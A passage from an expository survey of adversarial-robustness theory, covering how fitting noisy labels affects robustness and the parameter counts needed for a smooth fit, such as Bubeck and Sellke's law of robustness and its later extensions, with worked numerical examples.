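The covering theorem would need far fewer examples if images occupied a low-dimensional part of pixel space. Paleka and Sanyal tested this explanation with the DenseNet121 curves. In k dimensions, N grows roughly as (1/ρ)ᵏ, so an attacker with four times the radius should need only 1/4ᵏ of the label noise to cause the same adversarial error. The network's adversarial error was about 80% both at η = 0.7 with ρ = 0.001 and at η = 0.1 with ρ = 0.004. The noise rates differ by a factor of 7, and setting 4ᵏ = 7 gives k ≈ 1.4, which is far too low for photographs. The estimate is rough, especially since much of the error at η = 0.7 may be ordinary test error, but low dimension alone doesn't seem to explain the curves.

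Even a sharper theorem about all classifiers that fit noisy labels could not explain adversarial examples, because some of these classifiers are robust. Paleka and Sanyal give an example in which inputs are spread uniformly over the unit sphere in d dimensions and the true label depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. For any perturbation radius ρ below 1/4, with high probability some classifier fits 1.01ᵈ noisy examples exactly and has an adversarial risk that tends to zero as d grows. For d = 3,072, 1.01ᵈ is about 19 trillion.

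The classifier follows the true rule everywhere except at the mislabelled training points. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly at right angles to one another, so they are about √2 apart, and a new input is almost never within 1/4 of a training point. Few inputs are near the true boundary, because the first coordinate is almost always close to zero. (This also means that nearly all inputs belong to one class, so the example is not a realistic classification problem.)

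So interpolating noisy labels does not by itself force a classifier to be vulnerable to adversarial examples at realistic sample sizes. A classifier could fit those labels and err only at isolated points, but ordinary training doesn't produce one. Paleka and Sanyal conclude that the rest of the effect must come from inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

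They illustrate this with data on a horizontal line in a plane. A classifier could fit each wrong label with a T-shaped region whose narrow stem touches the line only at the mislabelled point. New inputs lie on the line, so they almost never land in the stem. The wide head of the T lies above the line, within distance ρ, so a small upward push can move any input beneath it into the region and cause an error. With about 1/η training examples, these classifiers can have a large adversarial risk, while a classifier that errs only at the mislabelled points has a risk proportional to ρ.

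Paleka and Sanyal trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on 50 points in three dimensions, with 10% of labels flipped. The points varied very little in the third dimension. Moving them by 0.04 in that direction took almost all of them into the region of a single class, so nearly every point had an adversarial example. Far fewer points were within 0.04 of a mislabelled example in the other two dimensions. The experiment shows how a network can spread an error to places where the test set has no examples, though it is too small to establish that image classifiers behave the same way.

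Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer, a number of examples polynomial in the input dimension and the number of hidden units, divided by η, guarantees a constant adversarial risk for some distribution on the cube. A proof would replace the exponential requirement on the number of examples with a far more realistic one.

### Two representations of the same data

Sanyal and colleagues constructed a problem in which the choice of representation determines whether a learner fits the wrong labels. Each input is a number within 1/4 of a whole number below 2ᵇ, and only about b of these whole numbers occur in the data. The true label is 1 if the nearest whole number, written in binary, has an odd number of ones at certain hidden positions, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the hidden positions are the first and third from the right, then 4 (binary 100) has label 1 and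 5 (binary 101) has label 0.

One learner works with the binary digits and considers only rules of this kind. Such a rule gives the same label to all inputs near the same whole number, so it cannot fit a wrong label among correct ones. The learner takes a majority vote near each whole number, then solves a system of linear equations to find the hidden positions. Another learner treats each input as a point on the line and labels it 1 if it falls in any of a chosen set of intervals. It can fit every wrong label by adding a tiny interval or leaving a tiny gap.

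| Representation | Training error | Test error | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits | About η | 0 | 0 for ρ below 1/4 |
| Intervals on the line | 0 | 0 | At least 0.1 |

The last entry holds for every union of intervals that fits the training data, provided n is at least of order b/(ηρ²), up to a logarithmic factor. Both learners run in polynomial time, so computing the robust solution is tractable.

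Accuracy and robustness do not conflict in this problem, because the robust learner loses only a perfect fit to the wrong labels. But its representation matches the true rule and is too rigid to fit the noise, and nobody knows of such a representation for photographs.

### Random errors and human errors

These theorems and experiments use uniform label noise, in which every example is equally likely to have a wrong label. Paleka and Sanyal prove that this is not much better than deliberate sabotage. Suppose an attacker can insert ηn wrongly labelled examples anywhere among the possible inputs, and places them so that a share R of the data lies within ρ of one. Uniform noise at the same rate puts at least a share R/2 within 2ρ of a wrong label, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the training set has

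$$\frac{2n}{R}\,\ln\frac{\eta n}{\delta}$$

examples. The logarithm appears because random errors have to hit every important region at least once, and some regions get several before others get any. With n = 50,000, η = 0.1, R = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2.3 million examples, 46 times as many as the attacker needs. The two kinds of noise are therefore similar in how their effects scale, but can differ considerably at a given sample size.

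Human labelling errors appear to harm robustness less than uniform label noise does. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet34 networks to interpolate versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which each picture's label was the majority choice of three people. About 9% of these labels were wrong on CIFAR-10 and about 40% on CIFAR-100. Networks trained on the same amount of uniform noise were less robust on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

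Paleka and Sanyal's explanation is that human errors gather in the long tail of rare kinds of picture. Suppose 10 common kinds each make up 5% of the data, and 10,000 rare kinds each make up 0.005%. Suppose also that 100 of the 1,000 training pictures are mislabelled, and that each wrong label makes every picture of its kind vulnerable. If the errors fall uniformly at random, almost every common kind contains at least one, and about 50% of new pictures are vulnerable. If all 100 errors fall on rare kinds, at most 0.5% of new pictures are vulnerable. Paleka and Sanyal prove a theorem of this form for data on a line.

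In support of this, they found that the pictures people had mislabelled had higher label memorisation than average, as expected of pictures from the tail. But people also tend to confuse classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, whereas uniform noise may label a cat as a lorry. The comparison does not separate the effect of this difference from that of the tail.

### Regression and the largest error within reach

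In regression, an interpolator can make large errors as well as small ones, and an attacker can choose among those within reach. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, by Jingfu Peng and Yuhong Yang, turns this into a result about every interpolating method. The adversarial risk is now the average squared error after the attacker has made the worst possible change to each new input:

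$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{\lVert z-x\rVert\le\rho}\big(\hat f(z)-f^*(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Peng and Yang allow the fit to miss each training label by up to a tolerance t, so t = 0 means exact interpolation. The target is β-smooth, the noise ξᵢ is Gaussian with variance σ², and the input density on the unit cube is bounded above and away from zero. Then the lowest adversarial risk that any such fit can guarantee for all β-smooth targets is of order

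$$\rho^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} + \int \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\lVert x_i-x\rVert\le\rho}\big(|\xi_i|-t\big)_+^2\,dx$$

where the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. Every method has to pay the first two terms, which come from the attacker's power to move the input and from the difficulty of estimating f\* from n examples. The integral is the extra cost of interpolation.

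The reason for the extra error is easiest to see when the true function is zero everywhere. Each training label is then pure noise, and the fitted function must come within t of it. An attacker who can reach several training points picks the one with the largest noise. Peng and Yang show that no further error is necessary by taking a good estimator that doesn't interpolate and changing its values only at the training points. They also show that continuous functions with sufficiently narrow spikes do equally well.

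When a model fits its training labels exactly, the error an attacker can cause depends on how many training points the attacker can reach. The table gives the expected value of the largest squared label noise among those points.

| Training points within reach | Expected largest squared noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0σ² |
| 10 | 3.8σ² |
| 100 | 7.7σ² |
| 1,000 | 11.9σ² |

The number of training points within the attacker's reach is roughly proportional to nρᵈ. If ρ stays fixed while n grows, the attacker has more points to choose from, and the risk of a model that fits the labels exactly grows like ln(nρᵈ). Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". The risk eventually exceeds that of predicting zero everywhere, because the target is bounded and the largest noise value is not.

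Fitting the labels slightly less closely does not solve the problem. Unless ρ is extremely small, an interpolator needs a tolerance of order σ√(ln n) to match the best possible rate. The largest of n noise values is about σ√(2 ln n), so with that much tolerance the function barely has to fit the noise.

Peng and Yang tested several methods on one-dimensional inputs. The table gives median squared errors for the target x³ − x, with 80 training points, noise of variance 0.5 and inputs between −2 and 2.

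| Method | No attack | Attack with ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, no interpolation | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, adjusted to come within 0.3 of every label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with spikes, exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour, exact fit | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer network with smallest weights, exact fit | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The local polynomial with spikes is the kind of estimator that achieves benign overfitting in low dimension. Without an attack, it is almost as accurate as the ordinary local polynomial, but under attack its error is five times as large. For another target, with ρ = 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 points lowered the ordinary local polynomial's adversarial error from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the error of the one with spikes from 1.233 to 2.246.

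A network with three hidden layers was also trained to predict the fuel economy of 300 cars from their weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and 1,000th pass through the data, the median test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. With ρ = 0.1, the adversarial error more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The relative increase was smaller when the network had seven input variables instead of two.

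Dimension limits what the theorem can explain about images. Peng and Yang conclude that interpolating networks of any architecture cannot achieve optimal robustness, which holds for a fixed dimension and a large enough sample. But if 50,000 inputs were spread evenly over the 3,072-dimensional cube, an attacker who could change each pixel value by 8/255 would on average reach fewer than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ of them, so the extra term would be negligible. As with the covering theorem, either images have a much lower effective dimension or networks spread each error far beyond its training point.

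### Linear models

The minimum-norm interpolator in linear regression does spread its errors, and Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that this makes it fragile even when overfitting is benign. An attacker who can change the input by a Euclidean distance of ρ can change the prediction ⟨θ̂, x⟩ by ρ‖θ̂‖. The adversarial risk is therefore at least

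$$\rho^2\,\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2 + \text{excess risk}$$

In the earlier example with 1,000 training examples, one strong coordinate and 100,000 weak ones, the interpolator stored the noise in the weak weights, which added only 0.01σ² to the excess risk. Each of those weights is tiny, but their squares add up to about 100σ². An attacker who changes an input by ρ = 0.1, about 3% of a typical input's length, can therefore add a squared error of about σ². A random change of the same length would add only about 0.00001σ², because it would almost never line up with the weights.

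More data makes this worse. Let V be the total variance of the weak coordinates, which is 10 in the example. The interpolator multiplies the strong weight by n/(n + V), so an accurate fit needs V to be much smaller than n. The squared length of the stored noise is about nσ²/V, which is then large. Hao and Zhang prove that when the conditions for benign overfitting hold and the noise is not too small, the excess risk tends to zero while the adversarial risk tends to infinity for any fixed ρ. Without noise, the interpolator is a projection of the true weights and can't be longer than they are, so the growth comes entirely from fitting noise.

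Hao and Zhang also prove that ridge regression, which penalises large weights, does not avoid the problem if the variances and the true weights both decline slowly enough across directions and the noise is not too large relative to the signal. Under these conditions, whatever the strength of the penalty, either the adversarial risk grows without limit or the excess risk exceeds the interpolator's by an ever larger factor.

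The trade-off does not always occur. In the example with one strong coordinate, adding a ridge penalty of 90 to the diagonal of XXᵀ reduces the squared length of the stored noise from 100σ² to about σ². The penalty also shrinks the strong weight by 9%, which adds about 0.008θ₁² to the excess risk. If θ₁² = σ², the total excess risk is about 0.009σ², slightly below the interpolator's 0.011σ², so the penalty improves robustness without reducing accuracy.

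The same divergence occurs in very wide two-layer networks in the regime where training acts as a kernel method. But Hao and Zhang's result requires the input dimension to be much larger than the number of examples, and CIFAR-10's input dimension is much smaller than its number of examples.

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, had earlier found a milder effect that does not depend on wrong labels. Their inputs have equal variance in all directions, and the attacker can make only changes that leave the true value the same. The table shows results from their formula for large samples, with d = 2n, ρ = 0.4 and true weights of length 1.

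| Noise variance | Adversarial risk of the interpolator | Adversarial risk of the best ridge fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1.13 | 0.86 |

Even without noise, the interpolator puts some weight on directions unrelated to the true value. A small penalty reduces this weight faster than it distorts the useful part. The attacker can exploit only the irrelevant weight, so the penalty lowers the risk under attack, although it slightly increases the ordinary risk. With noise, the penalty helps far more, and the interpolator does worse than predicting zero everywhere, which has a risk of 1.

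Fitting noisy labels can do less harm in classification than in regression. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that adversarially trained linear classifiers can overfit noisy labels and still have nearly optimal test error and adversarial risk, as long as the perturbations are moderate. They assume the data come from a mixture of distributions without heavy tails. This result applies when label noise is low, so Hao and Zhang consider it consistent with their own theorem. Error is also measured differently in regression and classification. Multiplying all the weights by 10 makes a regression model far more sensitive to attack but doesn't change any of a linear classifier's decisions. The classifier's robustness depends on how large its weights are compared with the scores it gives to typical inputs.

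## Why a smooth fit of noisy data needs many parameters

The minimum-norm interpolator in linear regression is fragile because it fits the noise with large weights, which make a linear function steep everywhere. A nonlinear model could instead fit each wrong label with a gentle local bump. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that, for many kinds of data, a smooth fit to n noisy examples in d dimensions needs about nd parameters, whereas about n are enough for a fit that need not be smooth. Their theorem generalises a conjecture about two-layer networks by Bubeck, Yuanzhi Li and Dheeraj Nagaraj.

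### The law of robustness

The inputs are scaled to a typical length of about 1, and the labels to lie between −1 and 1. In high dimension, two independent inputs are then usually about √2 apart. A function that gives them the labels −1 and 1 changes by 2 over this distance, so its Lipschitz constant L is at least about 1.4. A fit is smooth if its L stays near this minimum as the number of examples n and the input dimension d grow.

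The noise level σ² is the average variance of a label given its input. For labels of ±1 flipped at rate η, it is 4η(1 − η), or 0.36 when η = 0.1. Even the best possible prediction rule has a mean squared error of about σ² on the training labels, so a model with a clearly lower training error must have fitted some of the noise. The law of robustness concerns such models. With high probability, every function f in the model class satisfies

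$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 \le \sigma^2-\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L \ge C\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where C is a positive constant. For exact interpolation, ε = σ² and the bound is Cσ√(nd/p). With p = n, L must be at least of order σ√d, which is about 55σ for d = 3,072. The bound falls to order σ only when p reaches nd.

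The law has three assumptions:

- **Parameters.** The class has p real parameters, none larger than some polynomial in n and d, and a small change in the parameters changes the function only slightly.
- **Inputs.** Their distribution satisfies isoperimetry, or is a mixture of such distributions with far fewer components than there are examples.
- **Labels.** The noise level σ² is above zero. Without noise, the true rule might itself be smooth and belong to the class, and then a small class could fit the data smoothly.

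Isoperimetry means that every smooth function stays close to its average on most inputs. For every bounded function g with Lipschitz constant L,

$$\Pr\big[\,|g(x)-\mathbb{E}\,g| \ge t\,\big] \le 2\exp\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2\kappa L^2}\Big)$$

where κ is a constant. Gaussian inputs and inputs spread evenly over a sphere or cube all satisfy it. With d = 3,072 and L = κ = 1, a new input gives a value more than 0.1 from the average less than once in two million draws.

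A smooth function that is nearly constant on new inputs can hardly separate two classes, so the mixture version is the relevant one for classification. If pictures of dogs and pictures of aeroplanes come from separate components, a smooth function only has to be nearly constant within each component.

For a network with D layers, Bubeck and Sellke's general bound has Dp in place of p, and a weight used in many places counts as one parameter. Training a large network and then compressing it into a small one does little to avoid the bound, because if only s of the p parameters are nonzero, s replaces p and the size of the original network enters only through a logarithm. Stopping training at the noise level avoids the bound, which applies only to models whose training error falls below that level.

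### One smooth function rarely fits random labels

The proof is shortest for a finite class of N functions and labels that are fair coin flips between −1 and 1. Take one function f with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before anyone draws the data:

- The average value of f is at least 1 away from either −1 or 1. Suppose it is at least 1 away from 1.
- By isoperimetry, f equals 1 at a random input with probability at most 2exp(−d/(2κL²)).
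- About n/2 training examples have the label 1, and f must equal 1 at all of them. The probability of this is roughly exp(−nd/(4κL²)) at most.
- The probability that any of the N functions fits is at most N times as large. It is therefore negligible unless L is at least about √(nd/(4κ ln N)).

Computers store parameters with limited precision, so real networks form a finite class. With 32 bits per parameter, N is at most 2³²ᵖ, so ln N is at most about 22p. For 50,000 points on a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, with κ = 1, a network with 50,000 parameters that fits random labels must have L of at least about 6. The bound drops below 1.4, the minimum L for any such fit, at about 870,000 parameters, far fewer than nd, which is 154 million. The law is therefore a better guide to how the required size grows with n and d than to the exact number of parameters.

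For real-valued parameters, Bubeck and Sellke cover the parameter space with a fine grid, so that every function in the class is close to a function whose parameters lie on the grid. This step requires the parameters to be bounded. The logarithm of the number of grid points is about p times a logarithmic factor, so p takes the place of ln N.

When the labels are only partly noise, the argument uses the correlation between the fitted function and the noise. Write each label as the true average plus noise ξᵢ. If the training error is at most σ² − ε, then with high probability the average of ξᵢf(xᵢ) is at least ε/4. By isoperimetry, f(xᵢ) differs from its mean by only about L/√d, so the average correlation of one fixed function with the noise over n examples is of order σL/√(nd). Choosing the best of N functions raises this by a factor of about √(ln N). The correlation can therefore reach ε/4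 only if L is at least of order (ε/σ)√(nd/ln N), which is the law of robustness.

### About nd parameters are enough

A simple construction shows that the law can't demand many more than nd parameters. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost certainly all at least 1 apart, as long as n is at most polynomial in d. Place a cone of height yᵢ at each training input xᵢ, falling to zero at distance 1/2:

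$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\max\big(0,\;1-2\lVert x-x_i\rVert\big)$$

The cones don't overlap, so f fits every label and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. Storing the inputs and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers. Bubeck and Sellke use bumps of a slightly different shape and get the same count.

With fewer parameters, the same construction gives a steeper function. It first projects the inputs onto p/n dimensions, then places the cones. The projection shrinks the distances between inputs by a factor of about √(p/(nd)), so the cones must be narrower and L grows to about √(nd/p). For p between roughly n ln n and nd, this matches the law up to logarithmic factors.

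A smooth fit needs fewer parameters when fewer labels are wrong. If the true rule is smooth and takes few parameters to represent, the model can follow it and store corrections only for the wrong labels, which takes about ηnd numbers. The law gives a similar figure, since L can be of order 1 only when p is at least of order σ²nd, and σ² is about 4η for small η.

A smooth fit can memorise the training data without generalising. The sum of cones is very robust, but it predicts zero for almost every new input, because new inputs are about √2 away from all the training inputs.

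### The numbers for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments in which Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained networks of different sizes on MNIST. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at roughly 3 million.

MNIST has n = 60,000 images of d = 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke replace d with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives between 1 million and 10 million parameters. They consider this range a much better prediction than the classical rule of one parameter per example.

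The comparison is weaker than they suggest. The jump comes at 200,000 parameters, or about 3n, and the lowest value of nd in their range is 4.5 times that number of parameters. Only the slower improvement up to 3 million parameters falls within the predicted range. They themselves call the comparison highly speculative, partly because the experiments measured accuracy on attacked test pictures, while the law concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant. The attacks also limited the change to each pixel instead of the Euclidean distance.

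ImageNet has 14 million images of about 200,000 values each, and they guess that its effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000. The law then suggests that a robust model needs 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, but the networks that researchers were training for robustness had 10⁸ to 10⁹. On this view, good robust models for ImageNet might not have existed yet because networks were too small.

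The predicted number of parameters depends heavily on the values used for the number of training examples, n, and the effective dimension of the data. The usual ImageNet training set has 1.28 million pictures, and Bubeck and Sellke cite one estimate of about 40 for its effective dimension. The table gives n times the effective dimension for each combination of values.

| Training pictures | Effective dimension 40 | Effective dimension 2,000 |
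|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 5 × 10⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁹ |
| 14 million | 5.6 × 10⁸ | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ |

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, estimate that networks that fit ImageNet robustly have 10⁷ to 10⁸ parameters. This range is far below the figures in the right-hand column but compatible with the smallest figure in the table. Counting the parameters of the largest robust models can't settle the question either, because a robust model with 10⁹ parameters would refute one version of the prediction and agree with another. We also couldn't infer the model's Lipschitz constant from its accuracy under attack.

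The constants are a further problem. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the law with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512 in the bound on L. With κ = 1 and p = n, this version guarantees an L above 1 only if d exceeds about a million, even for labels that are pure noise. Full-size ImageNet images have fewer dimensions than that. Peter doesn't claim that these constants are the best possible, but any comparison with a real dataset amounts to setting unknown constants to 1.

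### Data without isoperimetry

Nobody knows whether photographs satisfy isoperimetry. Wu and colleagues dropped the assumption and allowed any distribution on the unit ball. They kept the assumptions about noise and parameters, and proved that fitting below the noise level then requires

$$L \ge C\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{p}}$$

The factor √d is gone because, without isoperimetry, a smooth function's values don't have to get closer to their average as d grows. Wu and colleagues conclude that p of order n may be enough for a smooth fit, and cite the sizes of robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models in support. Smaller models do suffice for some data, though the weaker lower bound doesn't prove this. Suppose 50,000 inputs lie on a 160-dimensional sphere inside the 3,072-dimensional space. With about 99% probability, they are still all at least 1 apart, so cones with only 161 numbers each are enough.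 The total is about 8 million parameters instead of 154 million.

Wu and colleagues also proved that, for any function that fits below the noise level, L is at least of order εn^(1/d), regardless of the number of parameters. When n points lie in a d-dimensional ball, each is typically within a distance of order n^(−1/d) of its nearest neighbour, and noise gives many of these neighbouring pairs different labels. A function that fits both labels in such a pair must be steep between the two points.

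This effect is negligible at the full dimension of images, because 50,000^(1/3,072) is about 1.004. At an effective dimension of 15, MNIST's 60,000 images give a factor of about 2. Wu and colleagues suggest avoiding crowding by shrinking very large training sets or adding coordinates to the inputs, but neither would help much for images at full dimension, where n^(1/d) is already close to 1.

Peter studied data between these extremes. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is a concave function, and Gaussians are the best-known example. Some of these distributions have heavier tails than isoperimetry allows, such as the product of Laplace distributions, whose coordinates are independent and have two-sided exponential tails. For such data, the probability that a smooth function deviates from its average by at least t falls like exp(−t√d/L) instead of exp(−t²d/L²).

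Peter proved that the law keeps its form and its constant under this weaker condition, provided that p times a logarithmic factor is at most 61n. If a smooth fit needed nd parameters, it would lie far outside this range. Outside it, the bound on L weakens to order εn√d/p, so it requires only about n√d parameters for a smooth fit. With d = 3,072, that is 55n instead of 3,072n. Peter also constructed log-concave data for which the weaker bound is correct up to a constant factor. The construction requires p times its logarithmic factor to be more than 2²⁸n, so it doesn't show what happens at realistic sizes.

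For general log-concave data whose variance in every direction is of order 1/d, the older theory weakens the bound on L by another factor of √(ln d), which is about 2.8 for d = 3,072. A proof of the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture, announced in 2026, removes this factor. The conjecture is that how tightly smooth functions concentrate under a log-concave distribution depends on the distribution's largest variance in any direction but not on the dimension.

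### Networks with unlimited weights

The limit on the size of parameters is necessary in general, because a single unbounded number can encode any amount of information. Bubeck and Sellke show that even a three-layer network can exploit this:

- Cut the sphere into 2ᵈ cells according to the signs of the coordinates. If n is at most 2ᵈ/100, most training inputs have a cell to themselves.
- There are 2^(2ᵈ) ways to give each cell a label of −1 or 1. Leave narrow gaps between the cells, so that each of these labellings extends to a function with a Lipschitz constant of order d^(3/2).
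- Build a network with one adjustable parameter a, whose value selects one of these functions.

With high probability, some value of a matches at least three quarters of the random labels. For d = 30, n can be about 10.7 million. With p = 1, the law would require L to be of order √(nd), or about 18,000, while d^(3/2) is only 164. The example is artificial, since a can be as large as 2^(2ᵈ) and Bubeck and Sellke can't describe the activation function explicitly. But it shows that no proof can remove the limit on weights for every kind of network.

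The original conjecture concerned two-layer networks with m neurons and weights of any size. It states that a network that fits random labels has an L of at least order √(n/m). Since p is about md, this is the same as √(nd/p). Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved it up to a logarithmic factor for every activation function made of straight pieces, including ReLU. The inputs must be Gaussian or spread evenly over a sphere in at least three dimensions. For ReLU and a fit ε below the noise level,

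$$L \ge C\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{(m+1)\,\ln\big(C'(m+1)nd/\varepsilon\big)}}$$

where C and C′ are constants. A grid over the weights would be infinite, so Shmalo covers the set of functions instead. Each ReLU neuron bends the function along a hyperplane, where the slope changes abruptly. Bends on different hyperplanes can't cancel, because most points of one hyperplane lie on none of the others. A function with Lipschitz constant L can't change its slope by more than 2L, so no bend can be larger than that. (On a sphere, the limit also depends on where the hyperplane cuts it.) However large the original weights are, the network is therefore equal to one with bounded weights, and the usual argument applies.

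Two neurons with very large, opposite weights show why this fails for smooth activation functions. Suppose their combined output is A(ψ(t + 1/A) − ψ(t)), where ψ is the activation function. If ψ is ReLU, the output is a ramp of slope A, so a large A makes the function steep. If ψ is smooth, the output approaches the derivative of ψ as A grows, so its slope can stay small. For general activation functions, Shmalo proves versions of the conjecture only for networks with up to three neurons, and the results for two and three neurons also restrict the dimension.

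Shmalo's theorem depends on the number of distinct hyperplanes along which the function bends, so redundant neurons don't make a smooth fit easier. Shmalo also shows that 2n neurons are enough for a ReLU network to fit well-separated data with an L of order 1.

### Steep somewhere or steep everywhere

The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere, so the law doesn't show that a small model is steep near typical inputs. Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, objects that a function could be very steep on a tiny set that inputs almost never reach, and be robust in every practical sense. Dohmatob therefore measures the average slope over the data distribution:

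$$\mathfrak{S}(f)=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}$$

The results concern two-layer networks in regimes where the output is linear in the trained weights. In a random-feature model, training changes only the output weights, and the first layer keeps its random starting values. In the neural tangent regime, training changes the first-layer weights so little that the network behaves like a linear function of them. When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and labels are noisy, fitting the data with error below the noise level requires 𝔖(f) to be at least the following, up to constants and logarithms.

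| Model | Scaling | Lower bound on the average slope |
|---|---|---|
| Either model, infinitely wide | n below d | √n |
| Random features, k neurons | k proportional to d | √n |
| Neural tangent, k neurons | k proportional to d | √(n/k) |

This seems to contradict a remark by Bubeck and Sellke that a function can interpolate the data with an exponentially small average squared slope. The sum of cones is one such function. Its slope is 2 inside the cones and zero elsewhere. For 50,000 inputs in 3,072 dimensions, the cones cover less than 10⁻⁹⁶⁰ of the sphere, so the average squared slope is practically zero.

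Both results are correct, because Dohmatob's apply only to functions of the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\varphi\big(\langle x_i,x\rangle\big)$$

or close relatives, where φ depends on the architecture and must have a nonzero slope at 0. A new input typically overlaps with each training input by only about 1/√d, but when φ has a slope at 0, every one of these small overlaps affects the output. In linear regression with n much smaller than d, for example, the stored noise adds a vector of length about σ√n to the weights, and this vector contributes to the slope at every input.

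The cones have the same form on the sphere, but their φ is exactly zero until the overlap exceeds 7/8, so each correction stays close to its training input. A function that memorises noisy data can therefore have a tiny average slope, but methods that spread each correction over the whole space make the function steeper at typical inputs. Paleka and Sanyal made a similar distinction between interpolation itself and the inductive bias of ordinary training.

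### Average distance to the decision boundary

For a classifier, the Lipschitz constant of the score is a poor measure, since rescaling the score changes the constant but not the predictions. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace it with class stability, which is the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently:

$$S(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\inf\{\lVert x-z\rVert : f(z)\ne f(x)\}\big]$$

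Their law covers a finite class of classifiers with two labels, and inputs that satisfy isoperimetry. Let p be the logarithm of the number of classifiers, which is proportional to the number of parameters up to a logarithmic factor, and suppose p is at least n. Let R\* be the lowest error that any classifier in the class achieves on new noisy labels. For large enough n and d, and under mild conditions on the shape of the decision regions, every classifier with a training error of at most R\* − ε has

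$$S(f) < \frac{C}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa p}{nd}}$$

With p near n, the average distance is at most of order 1/√d, and keeping it constant as d grows requires p of order nd. For some data, p of order nd is also enough. For example, Paleka and Sanyal's robust classifier on the sphere stores the mislabelled training points, which takes about ηnd numbers.

Unlike the Lipschitz version, this law has consequences for typical inputs. If the average distance to the boundary is S, at most a fraction S/ρ of inputs can be further than ρ from it. With S = ρ/4, an attacker limited to perturbations of size ρ can change the prediction on at least about three quarters of inputs. However, a large average distance does not guarantee robustness, since a sizeable group of inputs can still be vulnerable. Class stability also does not measure whether the original prediction was correct.

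Extending the result to real-valued parameters takes more care, because a tiny change in a parameter can flip every predicted label. For example, the score w·tanh(x) gives opposite classes for w = 0.001 and w = −0.001. Von Berg and colleagues therefore use the average of |g(x)|/L, where g is the score and L its Lipschitz constant. The prediction at x can't change within a distance of |g(x)|/L, so the average can't exceed class stability. The same requirement of order nd follows. Another approach is to keep the score and change the loss. *Does Order Matter* cites an extension of the law from squared error to a family of losses that includes the common classification losses.

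Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, to at least 99% training accuracy. They then increased the size of an attack on each picture until the prediction changed. The average size needed grew with the width of the network and levelled off in the larger networks, as test accuracy did. The usual measures based on the size of the weights did not follow test accuracy in this way.

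The trend agrees with the law but doesn't test it closely. The fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, and wider networks may be more stable simply because they predict better. An attack can also miss a closer point with a different label, so the measured distances may be too large.

### Fitting the data with a margin

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, count the parameters a ReLU network needs to correctly label every training point and everything within some radius of it. Their results hold for any set of distinct points, with no assumption about noise or the data distribution.

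Let Δ be half the smallest distance between two training points with different labels. No continuous function can have a margin of Δ or more around every point, because the balls around that closest pair would touch or overlap. The difficulty of achieving a margin depends only on the margin ratio r, the required radius divided by Δ, because scaling the data and the radius together doesn't change the problem.

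Without a margin, a network needs only about √n parameters to fit n points, plus d to connect the inputs. This seems to conflict with the law, but the count here places no limit on precision. Arbitrary labels for 50,000 points contain 50,000 bits, so 224 parameters would have to store about 224 bits each. Up to constants and logarithms, Kim and colleagues prove that the following numbers of parameters suffice for every dataset:

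- √n, as without a margin, if r is below 1/(5n√d);
- nd^(1/4)r^(1/2), if r is between 1/(5n√d) and 1/(5√d), with an arbitrarily small chance of error;
- nd²r⁴, if r is larger.

They also prove that some datasets require at least

$$\big(r^2\min(n,d)+1\big)\,d+\min\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}},\,\sqrt d\Big)\sqrt n$$

up to a constant. The first term comes from the width of the first layer. A layer with m neurons responds to at most m directions of the input, and an attacker can move a point in any other direction without changing the output. For some datasets, the first layer therefore needs at least r² times the smaller of n − 1 and d neurons. The second term comes from a standard limit on how many labellings a network of a given size can produce.

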